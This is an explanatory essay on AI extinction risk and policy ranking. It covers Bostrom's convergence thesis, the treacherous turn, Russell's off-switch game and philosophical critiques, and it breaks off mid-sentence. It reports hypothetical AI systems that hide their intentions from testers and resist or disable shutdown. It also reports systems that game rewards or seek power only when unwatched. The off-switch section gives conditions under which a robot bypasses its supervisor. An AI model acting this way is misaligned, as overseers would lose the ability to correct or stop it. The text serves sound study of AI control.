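# Should Extinction Risk from Advanced AI Decide How AI Policies Are Ranked?

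## The question and the terms it needs

Some people who study artificial intelligence expect companies to build AI systems much more capable than any human. They think people could lose control of these systems and everyone could die as a result. Others think this is improbable, or doubt that anyone can usefully estimate its probability. Governments have to make AI policy in the meantime. They can license developers, restrict the computing power used to build new systems, pay for defences or choose not to intervene, and each choice also affects medicine, jobs and national security. The question is how much a policy's effect on extinction risk should determine its rank.

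The simplest argument for letting it decide is a single multiplication. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives it while explaining why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The US Census Bureau, in *World Population Day* (2026), projected 8.2 billion people for July 2026, so the sum is:

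0.001 × 8,200,000,000 = 8,200,000

The 0.1% has to mean 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. The starting level does not affect the result. If the mathematicians instead removed one thousandth of a 10% risk, the expected number of lives saved would be 820,000. The figure of eight million is an average over possible outcomes. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the work would not change whether humanity survives, and in the remaining case it would save everybody. Gowers relies little on this calculation and says he is far too uncertain to press any particular view of the risk on his readers.

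Now suppose that a licensing law would reduce extinction risk by the same 0.1 percentage points. Few safety regulations could promise to save anything like eight million lives, which counts strongly in the law's favour. But the multiplication leaves out the law's drawbacks and whether another policy would do better, and it takes the 0.1 as given. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, list several policies in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*: tight regulation and licensing, early help for those who defend against AI attacks, a joint global project, a race to stay ahead while slowing opponents, and a halt. They favour the halt but concede that it would forgo useful AI, create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry. A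 government needs some way to weigh drawbacks like these against a 0.1-point reduction in risk.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has helped shape much of the argument. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), written when he was at Oxford, he argued that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should treat protecting its future as "a dominant consideration". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only the interests of people alive today and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

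Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that people could lose control of any "sufficiently capable machine". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that this is a lower bar than superintelligence. In October 2025, Russell signed a call to stop the development of superintelligence, according to Ammon News' *Wozniak, Branson, and Hundreds Urge Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*.

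### Superintelligence and loss of control

A *superintelligence* is an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field that matters. A system that outdid the best people at physics, engineering, persuasion and military planning would qualify, but a program that can only play chess would not, even if it beat every grandmaster. This definition is close to Bostrom's, which *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) quotes.

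*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems whose actions shape the world. Researchers call it active loss of control if, for example, an AI system copies itself to servers its owners don't know about and blocks every attempt to shut it down. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls it passive if companies and ministries hand over one decision after another to AI systems because their competitors do, until nobody can take the decisions back. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both.

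Researchers use the phrase "loss of control" loosely. Stix and colleagues reviewed the literature, found no agreed definition, and proposed three degrees. "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and their example is extinction. A probability of loss of control is therefore not a probability of extinction, because it can also include harm that people are able to contain.

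Accounts also differ on how the event would unfold. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) attributes to Russell's earlier work the view that there is a threshold, at which a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or does not. The same paper describes a rival account, in which human influence declines gradually and no single system ever seizes control. A government worried about the threshold would monitor the most capable systems, while one worried about gradual decline would have to track how many decisions its own institutions hand over to AI.

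### Probabilities and values

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. That number expresses the strength of Hubinger's belief, since there are no past cases from which to calculate it. For this reason, Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that such a percentage implies expertise nobody has. Bostrom defends credences on the grounds that people must act on what they know. Someone who cannot tell whether a cave holds a hungry lion has reason to stay out, even if the cave happens to be empty.

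*Expected value* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 99% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of ten lives, the same as a rescue that is certain to save ten. Many people would not consider the two equally good, and much of the dispute over extinction risk is about whether they should.

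A *tail outcome* lies at the extreme end of the range of possibilities, and is usually improbable and very bad. For a homeowner, it might be a fire that destroys the house. Writers on AI often call extinction a tail outcome, but whether it is one depends on whose credence one uses. At Hubinger's figure, extinction is too probable to be a typical tail outcome, and Gowers mentions that in some circles a 30% chance within five years is not an extreme view.

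### Extinction, existential catastrophe and catastrophe

*Extinction risk* is the probability that every human being dies. If a pandemic spared one person in a million, 8,200 people would remain, so humanity would not be extinct.

*Catastrophic risk* is the probability of very large harm from which humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed half the world would be a catastrophe in this sense if the survivors rebuilt. Laws set a far lower threshold. California's SB 53, which regulates large AI developers, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). An earlier version of the bill, as analyzed by a California State Assembly committee, set the casualty threshold at 100 people. The legal threshold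 is a political choice, and a policy that is good at preventing 50-death incidents may do nothing about extinction.

*Existential risk* is the probability of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom divides it into four classes, three of which don't require people to die out. Humanity might survive but never reach the technology it could have had. It might reach that technology in an irremediably flawed form, or reach it in a good form and later ruin its prospects. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean any intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its biology. In one of his examples of a flawed future, machines without consciousness replace biological minds and grow rich. Every human being might be dead in that future, so it would count towards extinction risk as defined above, but it would not belong to Bostrom's human extinction class.

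The case that matters most for AI policy is permanent domination, in which people survive but have no say. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction; people might survive at the margins of a future they can never change. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has said that anyone who wants to know what life is like for a species that is not the most intelligent should ask a chicken. Humans control chickens, which are numerous and in no danger of dying out. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that warnings of this kind shift from one harm to another, and asks which outcomes count as "similarly bad" to extinction.

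Ranking policies by existential risk, which includes permanent domination as well as extinction, can reverse their order under extinction risk alone. Suppose that one policy puts all advanced AI into a single, closely guarded project, which leaves a 2% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of permanent domination. A second policy spreads the work among several supervised developers and leaves a 4% chance of extinction and a 3% chance of domination. The single project has the lower extinction risk but the higher existential risk, 12% against 7%. Scher and colleagues would expect a narrower gap between the two risks in practice, since they think that AI systems able to disempower humanity permanently would plausibly also cause its extinction, either on purpose or as a side effect.

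### Three meanings of "dominate"

Bostrom's phrase "a dominant consideration" does not specify how extinction risk should affect the ranking of policies. A government could make extinction risk the *first test*, picking the policy with the lowest risk and considering other effects only to break ties. It could make extinction risk the *heaviest term* in a weighted sum, where other benefits still count and can together outweigh it. Or it could set a *limit* on extinction risk, reject every policy above it, and choose among the rest on other grounds.

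These methods can lead to different top choices from the same list of policies. The invented figures below count the loss of everyone now alive as 8.2 billion deaths and the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, as lives saved.

| Policy | Extinction risk | Lives saved by AI's benefits | Expected deaths from extinction | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0.1% | 0 | 8.2 million | −8.2 million |
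| Licensing | 0.5% | 50 million | 41 million | +9 million |
| Light rules | 1.5% | 150 million | 123 million | +27 million |

A government that uses the first test chooses the halt. If it uses the weighted sum, it chooses light rules, even though extinction has the largest weight. If it uses a limit of 1%, it rejects light rules and chooses licensing, the better of the two remaining policies.

The results also depend on numbers assumed in the table. If extinction counts as the loss of more than 12.5 billion lives, because future people matter too, the halt also wins under the weighted sum. Bostrom's most cautious estimate of the lives at stake is 10 million billion. At that weight, the other columns matter only if the risks are almost exactly equal, so the weighted sum works like the first test. The result under the limit depends just as much on where the government sets it. At 2%, light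 rules would pass and win.

Most current proposals look like limits, though few include a number. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Russell signed, demands a prohibition on development until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. Some AI companies have set their own stopping points. Under its published framework, Meta stops developing a model if it rates the model's risk as critical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which lists these frameworks, notes that they typically lack the explicit numerical thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. Scher and colleagues do give a number, writing that "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable", but they leave open whether 1% would be acceptable.

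### What a ranking by extinction risk has to assume

Whichever meaning a government adopts, it needs a chain of five claims before extinction risk can decide its ranking.

1. Loss of control is possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions: AI systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity.
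2. The probability that it leads to extinction is not negligible. If someone puts the chance of superintelligence at 50%, the chance of losing control of it at 40%, and the chance that extinction follows at 50%, the product is 10%. Cut each figure to a tenth and the product is 0.01%. Experts disagree about the first two steps as well as the last.
3. The loss is vast. Eight billion deaths are vast on any view, but how vast depends on whether people who do not yet exist count.
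4. The decision rule gives the loss its full weight. Expected value does this by construction. Other rules cap very small probabilities or ignore them, or look only at the worst case.
5. Policies can change the probability, and somebody can tell in which direction.

The last claim deserves more attention than it gets. Benthall argues that if the danger is an engineered virus, the direct hazard is the virus itself. On this view, a government serious about the danger would strengthen public health institutions and adopt rules against making such viruses, whoever or whatever designs them. The policy that lowers extinction risk most might then not be an AI policy.

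The three meanings of "dominate" also require different knowledge. The first test needs only the order of the policies, from safest to most dangerous. A weighted sum needs the size of the differences between them, such as Gowers's 0.1 points. A limit needs the level of risk under each policy, which is hard to know when informed people's credences range from nearly zero to above 10%.

Writers on this question accept different parts of the argument. Bostrom's 2013 rule, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Russell wants a risk ceiling, a maximum probability of extinction that developers must show they stay under. In 2026, Bostrom weighs the danger against the years of life that superintelligence could give to people already alive, some of whom would die during a long delay. Critics such as Gold reject the estimates of extinction probability, and therefore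 any ranking that depends on them.

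## Why Bostrom and Russell expect superintelligence to be hard to control

The first claim in that chain, that loss of control is possible, rests largely on two arguments. Bostrom asks what almost any very intelligent agent would have reason to do, whatever its ultimate goal. Russell argues that the usual method engineers use to build AI becomes dangerous once the machines are capable enough. Neither argument depends on the machine being conscious or hating people. When Bostrom and Russell write that a system "wants" something, they mean that it chooses actions based on how well those actions bring that thing about.

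### Bostrom's argument

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) separates an agent's intelligence from its final goals, which are the things it pursues for their own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might devote itself to curing disease, or to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

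Bostrom's definition of intelligence covers only the choice of means, which answers the objection that a truly intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless. He can also draw on David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but his thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning around it, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

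This step is a conceptual claim about which minds are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including one that respects people. He also thinks it would probably be easier to build a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi than one that values human welfare. That is an engineering forecast that needs its own evidence, and he made it in 2012, years before developers began training large language models on human writing.

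Bostrom's second step is the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which says that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The first of the five he lists is survival, because an agent that still exists tomorrow can go on working towards its goal. The second is keeping that goal unchanged, because the agent will then continue to pursue it. The other three are better reasoning, better technology and more resources, which help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar case in 2008 and called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom avoids the word because a machine could protect itself without feeling any drive to do so, just as people file tax returns merely to stay out of trouble.

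Even a modest goal might not limit how many resources an agent uses. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to count them again and again. Each count adds less certainty than the last, but the agent never has a reason to stop if it loses nothing by using resources and has no better use for them.

Bostrom attaches conditions to all five aims. An agent might change its own goals if partners could inspect them and would deal only with an agent that valued keeping promises. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need to become cleverer. Acquiring more resources may not be worth the effort if an agent lacks the technology to exploit them easily or faces rivals of equal power. So the thesis is partly conceptual and partly empirical. An agent is more likely to reach a distant goal if it survives, which is close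 to a truth of logic, but whether a real system will act on this depends on how it makes choices and what else it values.

Together, the two theses show how a harmless-sounding goal could be deadly. A superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to gather unlimited physical resources and remove threats to itself. Bostrom notes that humans might be threats and certainly are physical resources. The system might cooperate with people while this produced more digits. If it predicted that destroying humanity would produce more, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

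*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, explains why people might not expect this. In his story, driverless vehicles and military robots cause fewer accidents as they become smarter, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment. Its behavior keeps improving, so they release it, and it turns on them once it is strong enough to win. Bostrom calls this change in behavior the *treacherous turn*.

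The system need not have planned to deceive anybody from the start. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this more reliably, and it hides the idea until nobody can stop it. Bostrom adds that a system might even accept being shut down if it expected the engineers to build a successor with a similar goal.

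A system could in principle behave well only while it is weak. Whether any actual system would do so is an empirical question, but a hard one to answer, because good behavior in tests may not be evidence of safety. Suppose a tester has a 20% credence that a system is treacherous, and that safe and treacherous systems are equally likely to pass the test. If the system passes, the tester's credence should still be 20%. This scenario depends on the system learning to hide its intentions before it makes a mistake that reveals them, and on researchers being unable to look inside it.

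The last step in Bostrom's argument is that the first superintelligence could gain what he calls a *decisive* advantage, one great enough for complete domination of the world. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog, reconstructs the book's case from three theses: orthogonality, convergence, and this claim about the first superintelligence. The third thesis is empirical, since it depends on how fast AI improves and how closely competitors follow.

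Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, examined whether one team could gain a decisive advantage in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Christiano wrote that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would still have only a modest fraction of the world's output, and at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself with 90% if what it owned suddenly became far more important. Without such a jump, Christiano saw little reason to think AI exceptional. Another reader cited the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Others replied that disease and many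 local rebels had helped the Spaniards, and another commenter answered that an AI could find human allies too.

### Russell's argument

Russell's argument applies even if no single system pulls far ahead. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes the "standard model" of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. For example, a navigation program minimises travel time, and a reinforcement learning system maximises a reward, which is a score defined by its designers. Russell calls this model a mistake, although it has worked well in games and laboratories, where the designer can write down everything that matters.

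Russell argues that people in the real world cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* gives an example, which Thorstad (2026) quotes and then criticises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the medical trials. The objective was good, but it left out almost everything else people care about.

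Small versions of this error are common. Thorstad mentions an agent whose designers rewarded it for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another team wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's top. The robot instead turned the block upright and let it fall.

A mistake in the objective can do more harm in a more capable machine, because the machine can search through more plans. Suppose a city asks an AI system to cut average journey times and forgets to mention ambulances. A weak system adjusts the traffic lights a little, much as the engineers expected. A stronger system with the same objective might find that average times fall further if ambulances wait at junctions, since ambulances make so few of the journeys. A more capable system is also better able to stop people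 from correcting it. Russell expects capable machines to take pre-emptive steps to ensure that they achieve the stated objective, and thinks people could lose control altogether as a result.

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell answers several proposals for easy ways to avoid the problem. One is to leave out human goals such as self-preservation. He argues that this would not help, because even a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on. It cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Another proposal is to let the machine choose its own objectives. Russell answers that it would need some criterion for choosing them, and people would have to get that criterion right.

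Russell argues that a powerful optimiser can do great damage with an incomplete objective. That claim is conceptual, but his case also includes two empirical claims. The first is that people will keep leaving important things out of the objective, and the second is that developers will keep building machines that treat the objective as fixed. The bucket and block examples support the first empirical claim. The second has become harder to judge since language models arrived.

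### Machines that do not know what people want

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, restate the three principles from *Human Compatible*:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it does not know for certain what people prefer.
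3. Everything it learns about their preferences comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

Under the first principle, the machine should learn what people want without wanting the same things for itself. For example, a robot that watches its owner every morning should learn that the owner wants coffee, but it should not come to want coffee itself. "Behaviour" includes requests, commands and even inaction.

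Russell and his colleagues turned the principles into a mathematical model, the *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same payoff, but only the human knows how the payoff depends on what happens. The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of human preferences and updates these probabilities as it observes the human. Both have reason to communicate. The human might show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what a button does before pressing it.

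Russell reports three results for robots of this kind. Under certain assumptions about the robot's starting beliefs, the human is, on average, never worse off with the robot than without it. The robot tends to leave alone features of the world whose value it does not know. And under certain conditions, it has no reason to prevent people from switching it off.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, derived the result about switching off. Russell was one of the authors. In their game the robot is considering an action that would be worth U to the human. U is positive if the human would be glad of the action and negative if not. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

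- act at once and bypass the human, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and let the human either allow it or press the off switch.

A human who judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Deferring therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0. The robot doesn't know which that will be, so it compares averages:

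E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E stands for expected value. The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. The inequality always holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its expected value is never less than the expected value of U or less than 0.

Suppose that the robot gives the action an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20.

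Acting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Deferring: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Acting looks worthwhile even without the human, but deferring is worth twice as much because the human prevents a loss of 20 in 20% of cases. The robot lets the human reach the switch because the human's decision carries information that the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot gains nothing by waiting for a human who switches it off at random, since that decision carries no information.

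### When the robot stops deferring

Real people make mistakes. Suppose that the human makes the wrong choice at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. The human then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth:

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

Deferring to the human is worth more than acting, which has a value of 4, only if the human's error rate e is below one third. If the human errs 40% of the time, deferring is worth only 3.2, so a robot that cares only about the human's interests will disable the switch.

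The type of mistake the human makes also matters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives a general formula that allows different error rates for good and bad actions. If the human allows every good action but also allows bad ones at rate e, deferring is worth 8 − 4e in the example. This never falls below 4, the value of acting without asking, so the robot never gains by bypassing the human, even if the human approves everything and so provides no protection. If the human stops every bad action but also vetoes good ones at rate e, deferring is worth 8 − 8e, and the robot stops asking once e passes one half. In this model, an overcautious supervisor is more likely to be bypassed than a careless one.

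The result also weakens as the robot becomes more confident. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20 while the probability that the action is bad falls.

| Robot's probability that the action is bad | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Deferring wins if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
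| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

At 0.1%, the human has to be correct about 998 times in 1,000 before the robot will wait. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by consulting a perfect human and does worse by consulting a fallible one. People would sometimes want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

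But the table uses the robot's probabilities, which may be wrong. If a robot is mistakenly sure that a disastrous action is good, it will bypass the human in the situation the switch is meant for. The designers must therefore give it starting beliefs that don't rule out what people really want. This brings back part of the problem Russell wanted to avoid, although allowing for many possible preferences is easier than writing down the right ones.

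Designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose among. They also note as a limitation that the robot in their model can learn about the human's preferences only through the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

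*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human sees everything relevant, and finds new reasons for a robot to disable its off switch. Suppose a robot wants to delete some files and can see a backup that the human cannot. The human might sensibly forbid the deletion, so the robot does better by going ahead without asking. The robot would be right about the files, but people could not tell it from a robot that was wrong.

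Benavoli and colleagues proved that when a human's judgment is limited, a robot will remain under supervision only if it explicitly models its own uncertainty about the human's preferences. Standard neural networks, which make a single best prediction, do not do this. The researchers also found a flaw in a common way of training language models, in which people choose the better of two answers. Someone who finds the answers impossible to compare still has to pick one, and may pick differently the next day. The machine interprets this inconsistency as irrationality, which gives it a reason to defer less to the person.

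Russell himself names further difficulties. A machine that assumes people always act on their preferences will draw false conclusions, such as that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose. Preferences also change, and a machine might steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Billions of people want different things, so the machine needs some way to weigh their interests. Even if all of these problems were solved, somebody could build a dangerous machine on purpose.

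### Do most goals lead to seeking power?

Philosophers have criticized Bostrom's convergence thesis more than any other part of his argument. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people, yet few try to become billionaires, since the attempt would take years and probably fail. Some of Bostrom's defenders reply that a superintelligence could acquire such things with little downside. Gallow argues that this begs the question, because a downside is something an agent does not want, and under the orthogonality thesis we cannot assume what an unknown agent wants.

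Gallow then tests the thesis mathematically by considering an agent whose desires come at random from all possible desires, with no kind of outcome favoured in advance. In a single decision between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one option is to seize resources and the other is to leave them alone.

In more complicated decisions, the agent does tend to favour options that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. The bias towards predictable options can be slight. In one of Gallow's examples with three options, the agent chooses the most predictable one with a probability of about 38%, compared with 33% if there were no bias. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources, and concludes that the biases support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

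Other philosophers dispute further parts of the thesis. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow sides with Bostrom on this point, one of the few on which they agree. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts do not support the conclusion that superintelligence would be dangerous.

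In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may predict little, since it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The claim is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Bostrom worries about such agents, so his convergence thesis is strongest if a decisive lead is possible.

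Gallow's random desires also differ from what developers would aim for, since most of them would make a useless product. Companies want systems that can carry out long projects, most of which are easier with more money, time and computing power. They also want systems that do what customers ask, which should limit how far those systems pursue such resources. How training shapes goals therefore matters more than how many goals are possible, and Gallow, too, calls for more empirical work and less speculation.

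Thorstad grants that power is useful for many goals, but this does not imply that agents will pursue it. Bostrom's conclusion depends on the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because other things matter too. An AI system that cared somewhat about people could be just as restrained.

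Believers in convergence have tried to fill the gap in their argument with mathematics. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the thesis and proved that the best strategies for randomly chosen rewards tend to lead to states with more options. For example, suppose that an agent can shut down, which leads to one permanent state, or stay on and settle into any of nine others. If ten different rewards are assigned to the ten states in every possible order, the highest reward belongs to a state other than shutdown in nine tenths of the orders, and in those cases the agent stays on.

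Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with 90 harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same reasoning, about 91% of agents will choose to count sheep. If that prediction is right, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it is wrong, because a sophisticated agent would see that the 90 states are much the same, then we can learn little from counting states about whether an agent will resist shutdown. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, and that reshuffled versions of those values do not affect its behaviour.

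These objections show that nobody has proved the strong form of convergence. It may still be true, and a government choosing between AI policies has to consider unproven dangers. But the objections do remove any presumption that disaster will happen unless someone prevents it. Bostrom was more careful on this point than some of his readers. Gallow notes that Bostrom never set out a full argument for catastrophe as the default outcome, and wrote only that one could begin to see the outlines of such an argument.

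### Do language models have fixed objectives?

A different objection also applies to Russell, whose cancer example involves a machine that takes its instructions literally. Thorstad gave the same task to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because the aim was to save lives and this would cause needless harm. Systems that learn from vast amounts of human writing come to understand what people mean quite well, so Thorstad sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence would need its goals stated as a crude formula.

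This is a strong reply to the cancer example, and it undermines Bostrom's expectation that simple goals would be the easiest to build. It is weaker against the rest of the argument, because knowing what people want is part of intelligence as Bostrom defines it, and under the orthogonality thesis such knowledge can serve any goal. A system that understood morality and cared about it would refuse to spread tumours, but a treacherous system would give the same answer because it would know what people wanted to hear. However, if good answers can never count as evidence that a system is safe, it becomes very hard to test the theory of the treacherous turn by talking to a system.

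After training models on text, developers have many of them practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and reward them for success. Russell discussed these systems in a podcast in the summer of 2026. According to Gardels's summary in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, models trained this way pursue an objective relentlessly and do whatever is necessary to reach it. On this account, developers have returned to the standard model after moving away from it by training on human language.

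A system can acquire a goal that differs from the reward used to train it. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests, although nobody had written "collect keys" as an objective. Developers of language models likewise choose the rewards but cannot directly observe what the system has learned to pursue. Thorstad expects such errors to shrink as systems train on a wider range of situations, and argues that no known case comes close to the scale that Bostrom's conclusion requires.

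Punishing bad behaviour during training may not stop an AI system from seeking power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that seeking power often brings results that people reward. Penalties could then teach a system to seek power discreetly, or only when nobody is watching.

Language models also complicate Russell's remedy. In 2022 he thought that over the coming decade AI would probably move from single large neural networks to systems built from separate parts with clearly defined meanings. Engineers could identify where uncertainty about human preferences belongs in such a system. Today's leading models are still large neural networks, and the assistance game includes no method for making one of them uncertain in the right way. Evidence about how current AI agents behave, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026,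 bears on how likely loss of control is, but it does not provide such a method.

### A mechanism without a probability

The orthogonality thesis shows that a superintelligence with inhuman goals is possible. The convergence thesis and Russell's critique of fixed objectives describe how such a system, or one with a well-meant but incomplete objective, could come to resist control. None of this establishes how likely that is. Russell writes that the standard model makes a takeover by machines "almost inevitable", but he assumes that highly capable machines are built on that model and released into the real world. Forecasting from either argument would require knowing what goals training produces, whether people would detect bad ones in time, and how large a lead one system could gain.

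Bostrom and Russell describe different routes to disaster. Bostrom's most dramatic scenario requires one system that is far ahead of everyone else, and it leads directly to extinction because the system has reasons to remove people and use what they are made of. Russell's argument doesn't require such a lead. He doubts that AI will exceed human intelligence at a single moment, because abilities vary so much between kinds of task. His argument ends at loss of control, and extinction requires a further step. He also describes a future in which machines remain helpful and people gradually become too feeble to run their own civilisation.

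Russell thinks a better design could keep machines under control, but Bostrom's work suggests a reason for caution even about that, because he warns against relying on a machine's instrumental reasons to behave well. The robot in the off-switch game defers for an instrumental reason: the human knows something it does not. Once that is no longer true, the robot will stop deferring. By then, a robot whose design has worked will know what people want and will be trying to provide it, but one whose design has failed will be just as confident that it knows and will no longer let people switch it off.

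## Bostrom's rule for putting existential risk first

Bostrom's argument is a reason to prioritize preventing loss of control even if it is unlikely. An existential catastrophe would destroy humanity's future as well as its present, and he thinks the future could hold so many lives that a small change in the chance of catastrophe outweighs almost anything else. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) made this case to utilitarians, who hold that people should bring about as much well-being as possible. He based a rule of thumb on it in a 2013 paper.

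### The argument and its arithmetic

The two papers share four premises:

1. A person's life usually has significant positive value, and these values add up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
2. It doesn't matter when a life takes place, or whether the person already exists or will exist only because of what people do now.
3. The future could contain vastly more lives than the present.
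4. An existential catastrophe would remove all or most of that future.

Bostrom also assumes that people should choose by expected value. On that assumption, even a small reduction in existential risk can outweigh a very large benefit of another kind. He concedes in a footnote to the 2013 paper, however, that extremely small probabilities raise unresolved problems.

Bostrom says the first two premises are simplifications that he could relax. Someone who values friendship or noble character more than pleasure can accept the argument, as long as they don't count one person's welfare for less because many other people are happy too. He would also allow a little discounting, which means giving less weight to later lives. He can't allow much, because at a constant discount of 1% a year, a billion years of human life would count for only as much as 100 years do without discounting.

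For the third premise, Bostrom begins with a future confined to Earth. He supposes that the planet stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people, about an eighth of today's population. If each person lives for 100 years, the sum is:

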